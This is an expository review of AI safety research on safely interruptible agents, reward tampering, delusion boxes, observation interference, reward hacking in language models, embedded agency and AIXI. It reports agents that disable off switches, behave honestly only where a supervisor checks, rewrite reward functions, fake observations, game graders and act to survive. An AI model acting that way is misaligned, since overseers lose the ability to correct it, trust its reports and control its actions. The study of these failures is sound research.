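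A newer kind of tool more closely resembles the reporter from the vault story. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In one test, researchers had trained a model on facts about various personas. The model answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. The oracle sometimes did better than the model on the yes-or-no questions, possibly because it found knowledge that the model couldn't use in that format. If so, the model knew those facts by Demski's definition, but perhaps not by Christiano's.

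Such a reader can also leave out something the model knows. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts, in which case its failure to mention a secret is not evidence that the model has none.

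## Interrupted actions and corrupted signals in learning agents

The probes described above are used on networks that have finished learning. Other problems arise while an agent is still learning, if a supervisor keeps overruling it or if it can alter the signals it learns from. Both depend on the *agent-environment boundary*, which is where a model separates the agent from the world it acts on. Actions pass from the agent to the environment, and observations and rewards pass back. The thought experiments rarely specify what happens if something changes them on the way.

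### A robot that people carry in from the rain

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes brought in.

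The robot's experience fits two descriptions. Either outdoor work is worth 0.5, or it is worth 1 and people sometimes stop the robot from doing it. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn the second. They therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy and not as an event in the world:

Executed policy = θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (robot's own policy)

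I is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on what has happened so far, such as whether someone has pressed a red button. θ limits how often a press takes effect. The interruption policy is what the robot must do when stopped, such as stand still.

A learning agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This must hold whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever they make the agent do. θ can rise towards 1 but can't start at 1, because a robot that people stopped on every trip would never learn the value of bringing in a box.

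Two standard learning methods give different results. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates, written Q, of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, they move one estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q among the next available actions)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action executed next)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning's target always uses the value of the best available next action, so an interruption doesn't lower its estimate. Sarsa's target uses the value of the action the agent actually carried out, even if a supervisor forced it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They also show how to repair Sarsa by replacing the executed action in its target with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

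Suppose a robot on a small grid can reach its goal in six moves. The goal is worth 50 and each move costs 1. After three moves, the robot enters a square where, half the time, a supervisor freezes it for the rest of the run. It could instead take a ten-move route that includes pressing a button to disable the supervisor's switch. Without discounting, the two methods value the routes as follows.

| Method | Direct route | Route past the button | Choice |
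|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 10 = 40 | Goes directly |
| Sarsa | ½ × 44 + ½ × (−3) = 20.5 | 40 | Disables the switch |

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an idealized agent, one that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent machine would resist being shut down. But the guarantees apply only in the long run, and for Q-learning they require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. Orseau and Armstrong also assume the reward function is correct.

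Sometimes an agent should expect to be interrupted. If its owners switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, it should put its work in order first, but an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again won't do that. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Chosen actions and executed actions

Leike and colleagues saw the same difference between Q-learning and Sarsa on their own boards, and suggested that it arises because Sarsa is *on-policy* and Q-learning is *off-policy*. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, while an off-policy one can learn about a different policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction doesn't explain the difference.

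A standard Markov decision process has only one action at each step, so it cannot represent a robot that chooses to move but stands still because somebody has frozen it. Langlois and Everitt add P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. This equals the policy's probability of choosing a in the standard process, but in their model it can depend on the entire policy, so a supervisor may stop the agent because of what it would do in another state.

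Maximizing total reward, solving Q-learning's equations and solving Sarsa's equations all lead to optimal behaviour when nothing alters the agent's actions. When something does, they can lead to different behaviour. The standard description of Sarsa also becomes underspecified, because "the next action" could mean the one the policy picks or the one the agent carries out. Langlois and Everitt call these versions *virtual Sarsa* and *empirical Sarsa*, respectively. Both are on-policy, but virtual Sarsa ends up behaving like Q-learning.

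In their main example, a supervisor tests agents in simulation. The agent chooses between a simulated task and the real one, but 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. In either task, it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward.

| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

If the agent ends up with the real task, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would choose "exploit", the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

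Langlois and Everitt trained four methods on this problem 100 times each, and each method learned the same policy every time. The fourth, an *evolution strategy*, tries many policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs.

| Method | Task it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
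| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real task and was always honest would average 1.8. Q-learning does far worse because it plans as if there were no supervisor. It expects to earn 2.8 by exploiting the real task, but the supervisor repeatedly catches it. Empirical Sarsa learns that the real task ends badly and avoids it, but never learns that behaving well in the simulation would change this. The evolution strategy does learn this, and it behaves honestly where the supervisor checks and cheats elsewhere.

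Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways of escaping control. An agent may steer towards situations where nobody will overrule it, as empirical Sarsa does, or it may shape its policy to get the supervisor's approval. The evolution strategy can do both. They argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best choices despite their poor scores, because their failures make the faulty reward obvious.

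A method that ignores alterations can be the wrong choice, as another of Leike and colleagues' boards shows. A bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal, and drinking it earns a small reward but makes the agent stumble. In Langlois and Everitt's version, a random move then replaces the agent's chosen move 90% of the time, usually taking it away from the goal. The two methods that left the off switch alone, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it, but they had disabled the off switch.

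In the model, the supervisor and the whisky both replace the agent's action with another. People want the agent to ignore the supervisor's interruptions but plan around the whisky's effects, and the agent can't tell the two apart from its experience. The designer can supply the missing distinction through the training data. If the data record the move the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the change as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

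### The delusion box

The same boundary also causes trouble with the agent's observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a *delusion box*, which stands for anything that lets an agent change its own observations. Information from the world passes through the box before reaching the agent. The agent can rewrite the box's program, which at first passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealized agents would rewrite the program.

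| Agent | What it wants | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High observed reward, between 0 and 1 | Yes, to show a reward of 1 every time |
| Goal-seeking | To observe, as soon as possible, that its goal is met | Yes, if faking this is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Yes, to show something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | To learn as much as it can about the world | Not consistently |

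The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two-thirds for an agent that expects 0.5, and about 91% for one that expects 0.9. The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it can't learn much from messages it wrote itself. It behaves as designed, but it might not be very useful to an owner who wants it to sort boxes.

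An agent with a permanent reward of 1 is not necessarily harmless. Ring and Orseau next suppose that the world can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only alternative program is a simple one that always earns 0. The reinforcement-learning agent can then lose reward only if something changes its code, so the best such agent acts exactly like one whose sole aim is to survive. It can still observe its surroundings, since it has to fake only the reward. Ring and Orseau argue for most of their results informally, but this argument is fairly convincing within its simplified setting.

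### Changing the reward function or what it sees

An agent with a delusion box might fake the reward itself or the evidence the reward is based on. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and three colleagues treat these as separate problems. Their causal diagrams show three routes from the agent's action to its reward. The first, which the designer wants the agent to use, runs through the state of the world. The second runs through the reward function, usually a computer program, which the agent might rewrite. The third runs through the observations that the reward function receives. A self-driving car would take this third route if it found a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived, and therefore stopped driving.

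A grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates the second route. The agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximizer sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, while the correct function would give it 0.

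An obvious remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching the rewards. But this agent can be built in two ways, which behave differently when the user wants to make a correction.

- One agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour. It avoids the user so that it can keep gathering rocks.
- The other plans as if its present function will control all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

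This is again the choice between Sarsa and Q-learning. The paper suggests that some versions of Sarsa may naturally be of the first kind and Q-learning of the second. The second kind of agent is easier to correct, but the first better protects a good reward function from accidents.

The designer could also have the agent learn what the user intends, treating corrections as evidence. This agent goes straight to the user. It has an incentive to gather more information, which is usually good, but it might do so by interrogating the user forcefully. It also relies on the designer's account of how corrections relate to the user's wishes, and it can fail if that account is wrong, as Carey's robot with the sign error did.

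None of this prevents the agent from feeding false observations to an intact reward function. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and its current reward function would count them. Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The fake diamonds would then earn no reward, because the agent knows they aren't real.

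The agent's beliefs are now the weak point. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. The reward function also has to match the way the agent encodes its beliefs. Suppose an agent stores 90% confidence in one possibility and 10% in another as (0.9, 0.1). If further training makes it store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. The people who wanted to question the machine guarding the diamond vault similarly needed a way to translate its beliefs.

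Another possible remedy is a reward function that takes the agent's full history of actions and observations as input. In principle, it could reward the agent only for following the right steps, but anyone who knew those steps could program them directly. This remedy also fails if the agent can replace the reward function, because the original function would no longer determine the agent's reward. The paper therefore recommends combining remedies for the two kinds of tampering.

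Its diagrams rely on several assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. More basically, the designer has to say which part of the world is the reward function and which changes to it are legitimate. A standard Markov decision process contains squares and numbers, and nothing in it marks a step onto one square as tampering. The designer has to draw a similar line for the camera. An agent may turn its head but not hold a picture in front of the lens, although the camera accurately shows what is in front of it in both cases.

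### An assistant that hides things to help

An agent may also interfere with what people see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that wants exactly what its user wants would ever do this. They define an interfering action as one that gives the user less information than another action with the same effects on everything else.

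In one example, a user lists ten versions of CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics cards. Only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. She doesn't know which ones work, but her assistant does. The assistant can't message her, but it can remove versions from the list. The best policy is to remove every incompatible version, which counts as interference under the definition.

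But if she knows that the assistant does this, the shorter list tells her more than the full one would, because it also tells her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which judges the assistant's whole policy instead of each action. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies for the user and assistant that avoids interference in this second sense, although interference in the first sense is sometimes unavoidable. "Interfering with observations" had been left undefined, and the two definitions classify the same list differently.

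The proof assumes that people act optimally. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, but she doesn't know which setting is better. The full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. She makes mistakes according to the same formula as the human in the off-switch game, with β set to 1 and U replaced by the expected difference between the settings. With the summary, the expected difference is always 4, and she averages about 3.93. With the manual, it is equally likely to be 7 or 1. When it is 1, she chooses wrongly 27% of the time, which lowers her overall average to about 3.86. The assistant should therefore hide the manual, which counts as interference under both definitions.

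In another case, which looks more like a trick, an assistant wants to know whether a user prefers graphics machines or ordinary ones, but only two ordinary machines are available. It disguises one as a graphics machine and watches which she picks. If she picks the one she likes best, the assistant learns something useful for later decisions. It wouldn't need the disguise if she could tell it her preference. Emmons and colleagues don't call this deception, because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still judge accurately how likely each possibility is. Real users may not know the policy, and then the distinction between this and deception matters much less.

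### Whether trained agents want reward

Most arguments about tampering assume that training produces an agent that pursues reward. Langlois and Everitt's results already cast doubt on this, since Q-learning settled on a policy that earned −2.6 when 2.7 was available. They saw something similar with REINFORCE, a *policy-gradient* method, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. It had to choose among options worth 1, 0 and −1 in a setting that favoured whichever options the policy chose least. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst option and averaged 0.55, while REINFORCE divided its choices between the two best options and averaged −0.54.

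Alexander Turner made a broader objection in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that policy-gradient training won't usually produce a "reward optimizer", which the essay defines as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing its task than complete its task without reward.

Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish going in, such as recognizing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button changes its tendencies. But it has no particular reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its interest in rubbish, not in button presses. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it might turn the robot into one that no longer cared about rubbish.

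Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people mostly care about other things. The theorems that guarantee optimal behaviour don't settle the matter, because they require an agent to explore everything. A person who never tries cocaine, for example, never learns to seek it. Turner accepts that reward *can* become an agent's goal and that the choice of learning method might matter. One commenter agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but was sceptical of the particular departures from pure optimization that Turner described.

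Language models have since raised some doubt about the argument, because they often exploit flaws in their tests, for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner replies that this is a different phenomenon, because a model that hard-codes answers has found an unintended way to score well but hasn't tried to control the score itself. A reader responded with the example of a model that was told to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. In the terms of the rocks and diamonds, the model tampered with the reward function's input.

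In the follow-up, Turner gives up one of his original arguments, that an agent would form other goals before it learned what reward was. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

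In a 2024 experiment that tested tampering directly, Denison and co-workers trained models on a series of tasks that became easier and easier to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. Turner counts 8 cases in 33,000 trials and takes this as support for the original essay. Uuk and colleagues give more weight to the tampering having happened at all, since nobody had trained the models to do it, and to its persistence after two kinds of further training. They also point out that the training series was artificial and that such conditions may not arise naturally. Both readings are consistent with the numbers, because the low rate is evidence against a strong general desire for reward but doesn't show that a model with different training would lack one.

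More recent evidence comes closer to testing motives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the effect of a model's beliefs about its grader on its behaviour. The method trains a model on invented documents that describe a grader with certain preferences, repeats this with documents that describe the opposite preferences, and compares the model's behaviour. Because the method changes the model's beliefs, researchers don't have to guess its motives from behaviour that several motives could explain.

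Tests of OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss-120b using the method showed that models trained by reinforcement learning, without safety training, tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. On some coding and alignment tasks, this tendency grew over the course of o3's training. In one hand-picked transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model reasoned openly about gaming the grader.

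Choosing the even number there would mean getting the reward without doing the task, which meets half of Turner's definition. It wouldn't meet the stricter test Turner has since proposed, which also requires the system to try to influence the reward signal itself. The result is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to how they are graded. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, which have had safety training.

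"Wanting reward" may also be too vague. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* separates several motives that training could favour. A model might care about the reward that follows a single action, or about being selected for deployment, even if that means getting less reward. It distinguishes these motives from a habit of hard-coding answers, which involves no interest in reward or selection. Models of all three kinds might cheat on the same test, but one that wanted to be deployed would have a reason to behave well whenever cheating might get it rejected.

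Developers have to deal with the cheating whatever its motive. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that recent frontier models still exploit their rewards and have sometimes caused real-world incidents. In its experiments, an automatic monitor penalized the cheating it detected during training. The models stopped using the tricks the monitor could detect but still learned the ones it missed.

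## Agents that are part of the world they model

An agent with a delusion box can falsify its observations, but the world can't interfere with its reasoning unless the modeller adds a special exception. A real machine has no such protection, because it runs on hardware that is part of the world it is trying to predict.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference between *dualistic* and *embedded* agents with two characters. Alexei, who is dualistic, is playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, and he never has to think about himself because nothing in the game can affect him. Standard reinforcement learning describes agents like Alexei. Emmy, who is embedded, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head, and she is made of the same material as everything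 else in it.

### AIXI and the anvil

The most complete theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be running the game. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and answers each one with an observation and a reward. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. At step k it then chooses

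aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that fits a given history. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the world might do next, and the maxima express the assumption that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step, up to the final step m.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. Going left earns 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one. Going right earns 0 under the shorter program and 5 under the longer one. Left is therefore worth 8/9 and right is worth 5/9, so AIXI goes left. When all possible programs are included, no computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, however long it runs.

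In one thought experiment, AIXI controls a robot arm with an anvil within reach and its own computer on the floor below. Every program AIXI considers treats its actions as inputs from outside, like Alexei's button presses, so none describes a world in which the computer on the floor produces those actions. Critics therefore argued that AIXI might drop the anvil on its own hardware to see what would happen. *The Problem with AIXI*, written partly as a mock dialogue between a critic and a defender, lists this "immortalism" as one of three signs that AIXI is built on a false separation of mind and world.

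The story is less conclusive than it sounds. Any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake before it has learned to avoid it, and people who believe in an immaterial soul still get out of the way of falling objects. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) points out that AIXI can also represent something like its own death. Some of the programs AIXI uses to model its environment stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

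Whether the agent avoids that state depends on whether its future rewards are positive or negative, which the anvil story doesn't specify. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can earn a reward of 0.5 in each of ten more steps. Living is worth 5 and dropping the anvil is worth 0, so it leaves the anvil alone. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −5 and the agent drops the anvil. Shifting all rewards by the same amount normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it does because death always counts as 0.

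AIXI doesn't know its environment. Each step it survives rules out programs that would have ended by then, so it grows more confident that it will survive on its present course, even if the real danger is high. It may or may not expect other actions to kill it. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. It therefore generally won't learn the value of dropping the anvil before it does so, when it is too late.

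The definition also leaves open what AIXI should conclude if somebody tampers with its hardware so that it chooses to move the arm right and the arm moves left. AIXI could treat "left" as the action it chose, in which case it would learn nothing about its hardware. In one proposed variant, it works out what it would have chosen and compares that with what the camera shows. It could then learn that interfering with the computer causes unwanted movements, and might infer that dropping an anvil on the computer would interfere permanently. The two versions behave identically as long as nobody tampers with the machine, so the original definition fits both.

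### Testing the claimed failures

An obvious way to make AIXI less dualistic is to have it predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observed in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that researchers had "usually assumed (but not proven)" that this would fail. They named the agent *joint AIXI* and looked for proofs.

Joint AIXI's programs produce the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, rather than receiving actions as input. The agent evaluates an action by conditioning on it, so the action counts as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs have equal weight, and one gives the agent a 90% chance of going left while the other gives it 10%. Considering "left" shifts their weights to 0.9 and 0.1, whereas in ordinary AIXI the weights would stay equal.

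Joint AIXI's choices are too hard for any of its programs to compute, so the true sequence is not among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions. They therefore supposed that an adversary picks the actions and asked whether the agent would still learn to predict what follows each one.

The negative result concerns one of the simplest possible worlds, where each signal the agent receives is a copy of its last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the correct signal keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct signals shrinks to zero. If that level were 0.9, fifty such drops would reduce the probability of the whole sequence to about 0.5%. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule, because the probability it assigns to the whole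 sequence never falls below a fixed positive number.

Wyeth and Hutter get their positive result by rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities, which can add up to less than one. If the agent gives 0.6 to one signal and 0.2 to the other, these become 0.75 and 0.25. The rescaled agent learns to predict any computable world that contains no chance and never ends, whatever actions the adversary picks. They think the result is unlikely to extend to worlds with chance, though nobody has settled this. Rescaling also creates a problem for the anvil story, because it eliminates the 0.2 shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the agent's estimate of the probability of its own death.

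Wyeth and Hutter also mention another way to combine the programs, weighting them only by how well they predicted the observations and rewards. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives the true signals at least as much probability as ordinary AIXI does, so it would learn the copying world. The failure therefore seems to come from letting the agent's own actions change the weights, which happens when the mixture conditions on those actions instead of treating them as interventions.

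These theorems are about prediction, and none of them shows an agent destroying itself. The negative theorem requires a sequence of actions that no computer program could generate. A joint AIXI that picked its own actions might never produce such a sequence, so we still don't know whether it would behave well in an ordinary world.

### Hypotheses that contain the agent

AIXI has as much difficulty with other agents like itself as with its own hardware. If two AIXI agents play a game, neither one's hypotheses include the other. Adding the opponent's strategy to an agent's hypotheses doesn't help, because that changes the agent's own best strategy, which the opponent then has to add to its own, and so on. An agent has a *grain of truth* if its hypotheses include the real world, and many guarantees about learning depend on this.

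An earlier solution used a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle can answer such borderline questions at random, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and there is no contradiction. This lets a version of AIXI consider hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this version an excellent approach, but it assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

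In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents whose hypotheses are entire "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions as well as everything that happens to it. Self-AIXI also predicts its own behaviour, but it keeps separate models of itself and its environment. With a single model, evidence about the agent can also be evidence about its environment, and vice versa.

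To give such agents a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective oracle and also propose an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that combines all programs, including those that consult the predictor itself. It therefore considers universes containing an agent that relies on it. They prove that such a predictor exists, and that an agent using it will come to correctly predict its own behaviour and that of similar agents around it. But all agents that use it must have the same prior beliefs, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The reflective oracle has neither restriction, though it assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish.

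The single model changes what the agent does when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. An agent that intervenes on its own choice holds the copy's choice fixed, so defecting always earns more. An agent that conditions on its choice expects the copy to do the same, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

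This work solves the problem of representation by letting an agent consider worlds that contain it, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns what would happen if it behaved differently. Meulemans and colleagues show that almost any behaviour can be the best response to some set of beliefs that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its habits would end in disaster, and so never make the change that would prove it wrong. By the same reasoning, an agent that can represent its own hardware could still be wrong about what the anvil would do to it.

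Another condition, a *grain of uncertainty*, requires the agent to give every possible history nonzero probability, including histories in which it takes actions it would never choose. Otherwise its expectation given such an action would be undefined. An agent that knows its own program well may not be able to meet this condition.

### The five-and-ten problem

Somebody puts a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill on a table and lets an agent take one. The agent wants only money. It knows its own program and the rules of its small world, in which it receives whatever it takes. Demski and Garrabrant give this agent a simple procedure:

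1. Search for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y".
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

It seems that no such proof could exist. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5.

Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose P is provable. The agent will eventually find a proof and, since 5 is more than 0, take the 5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if P is provable, P is true.

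The agent knows its own program, so it can prove that last sentence. This is where Löb's theorem comes in:

□(□P → P) → □P

The box means "it is provable that". By the theorem, if you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, you can prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the 5. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the statement that led it to the wrong choice is true in the logical sense.

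The story doesn't define "if I took the 10", which makes the phrase an undefined concept in this report's terms. The standard readings of it conflict for an agent that is certain to take the 5.

| Reading of "if I took the 10, I would get …" | Result |
|---|---|
| The "if" of formal logic | True for any amount |
| Conditioning on taking the 10 | 0/0, undefined |
| Intervening to make the choice 10 | $10 |

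The easiest fix is to change the order of the search. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first, and accepts any proof about what both choices lead to, will quickly find that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. However, misleading proofs can be short too. If somebody rewrites the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the proof of the actual payoffs gets longer while the misleading one hardly does, and the agent takes the 5 again.

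Another repair is the *chicken rule*, which a commenter on *question issue with the 5 10 problem* describes as taking the 10 if you prove that you will take the 5. An agent that applies such a rule to every action can't prove in advance what it will do, provided its logic is consistent. The proof of P relied on ruling out the 10, so it no longer works. The rule blocks a bad argument but doesn't explain what "if I took the 10" means.

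Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation doesn't help much. If it is 95% sure that it faces this choice, the same reasoning can still go wrong when it considers the case where it does. Uncertainty about its hardware can make things worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would have to be malfunctioning to do so. The agent is reasoning badly if that expectation is its only reason for going left.

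A more promising idea is for the agent to try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it has real evidence about the 10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this as a counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical claims. These probabilities work like market prices. Someone who bets that the neglected action would go badly never loses money, because the agent never takes it, but occasional experiments would show that the bet is wrong.

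An action may have different results as an experiment than as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. If the agent stole only as a rare, random experiment, it might go unpunished and could conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

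The remaining fix is to stop the agent from reasoning about its own program when it evaluates its choices. A reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* noted that one such proposal works by restoring the barrier between the decision process and everything else. Intervening on the choice does much the same. Both give the obvious answer when the agent is choosing between two banknotes, but they are less satisfactory when the world contains copies of the agent, because it isn't clear whether changing the agent's choice should also change theirs.

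Demski and Garrabrant point out that the problem looks easy from outside because we have already divided the world into an agent and a hole where another agent could go, "which is most of the work". That seems right, and it means a repair based on intervention has to specify which part of the world to intervene on.

### Finding the agent in a causal model

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experiment for deciding whether a system is an agent. They define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

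In the first example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If somebody usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, the two probabilities swap and the mouse chooses left.

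To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give every variable in the causal diagram a *mechanism* variable, which represents the rule for how the original variable depends on its causes. They change one mechanism at a time and see which others respond. A variable is a decision if its mechanism adapts to changes in other mechanisms, but stops adapting once the variable no longer affects anything. A variable is a goal if the agent responds to changes in the variable's mechanism even when the variable affects nothing else. The mouse's position isn't a goal, because the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

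By this definition, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same usually applies to a trained network that has stopped learning.

The method corrects a mistake in an earlier diagram of an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. In 2019 Paul Christiano questioned diagram-based analysis because an apparently reasonable diagram of this system treated only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's prediction to its accuracy score. The usual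 analysis therefore implies that the system isn't trying to influence either, although it is designed to get reward.

Suppose the first action earns 2 and the second earns 5. The critic learns to predict 2 and 5, and the actor picks the second action. If the rewards are swapped and the critic relearns, the actor switches to the first. If the rewards are swapped but the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor still picks the second. The actor does change if someone alters the predictions directly. The critic adapts to the rewards and the actor adapts to the critic's predictions, so the correct diagram has two agents with different goals. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent is also accurate, and it shows that the system has an incentive to influence the world and its reward.

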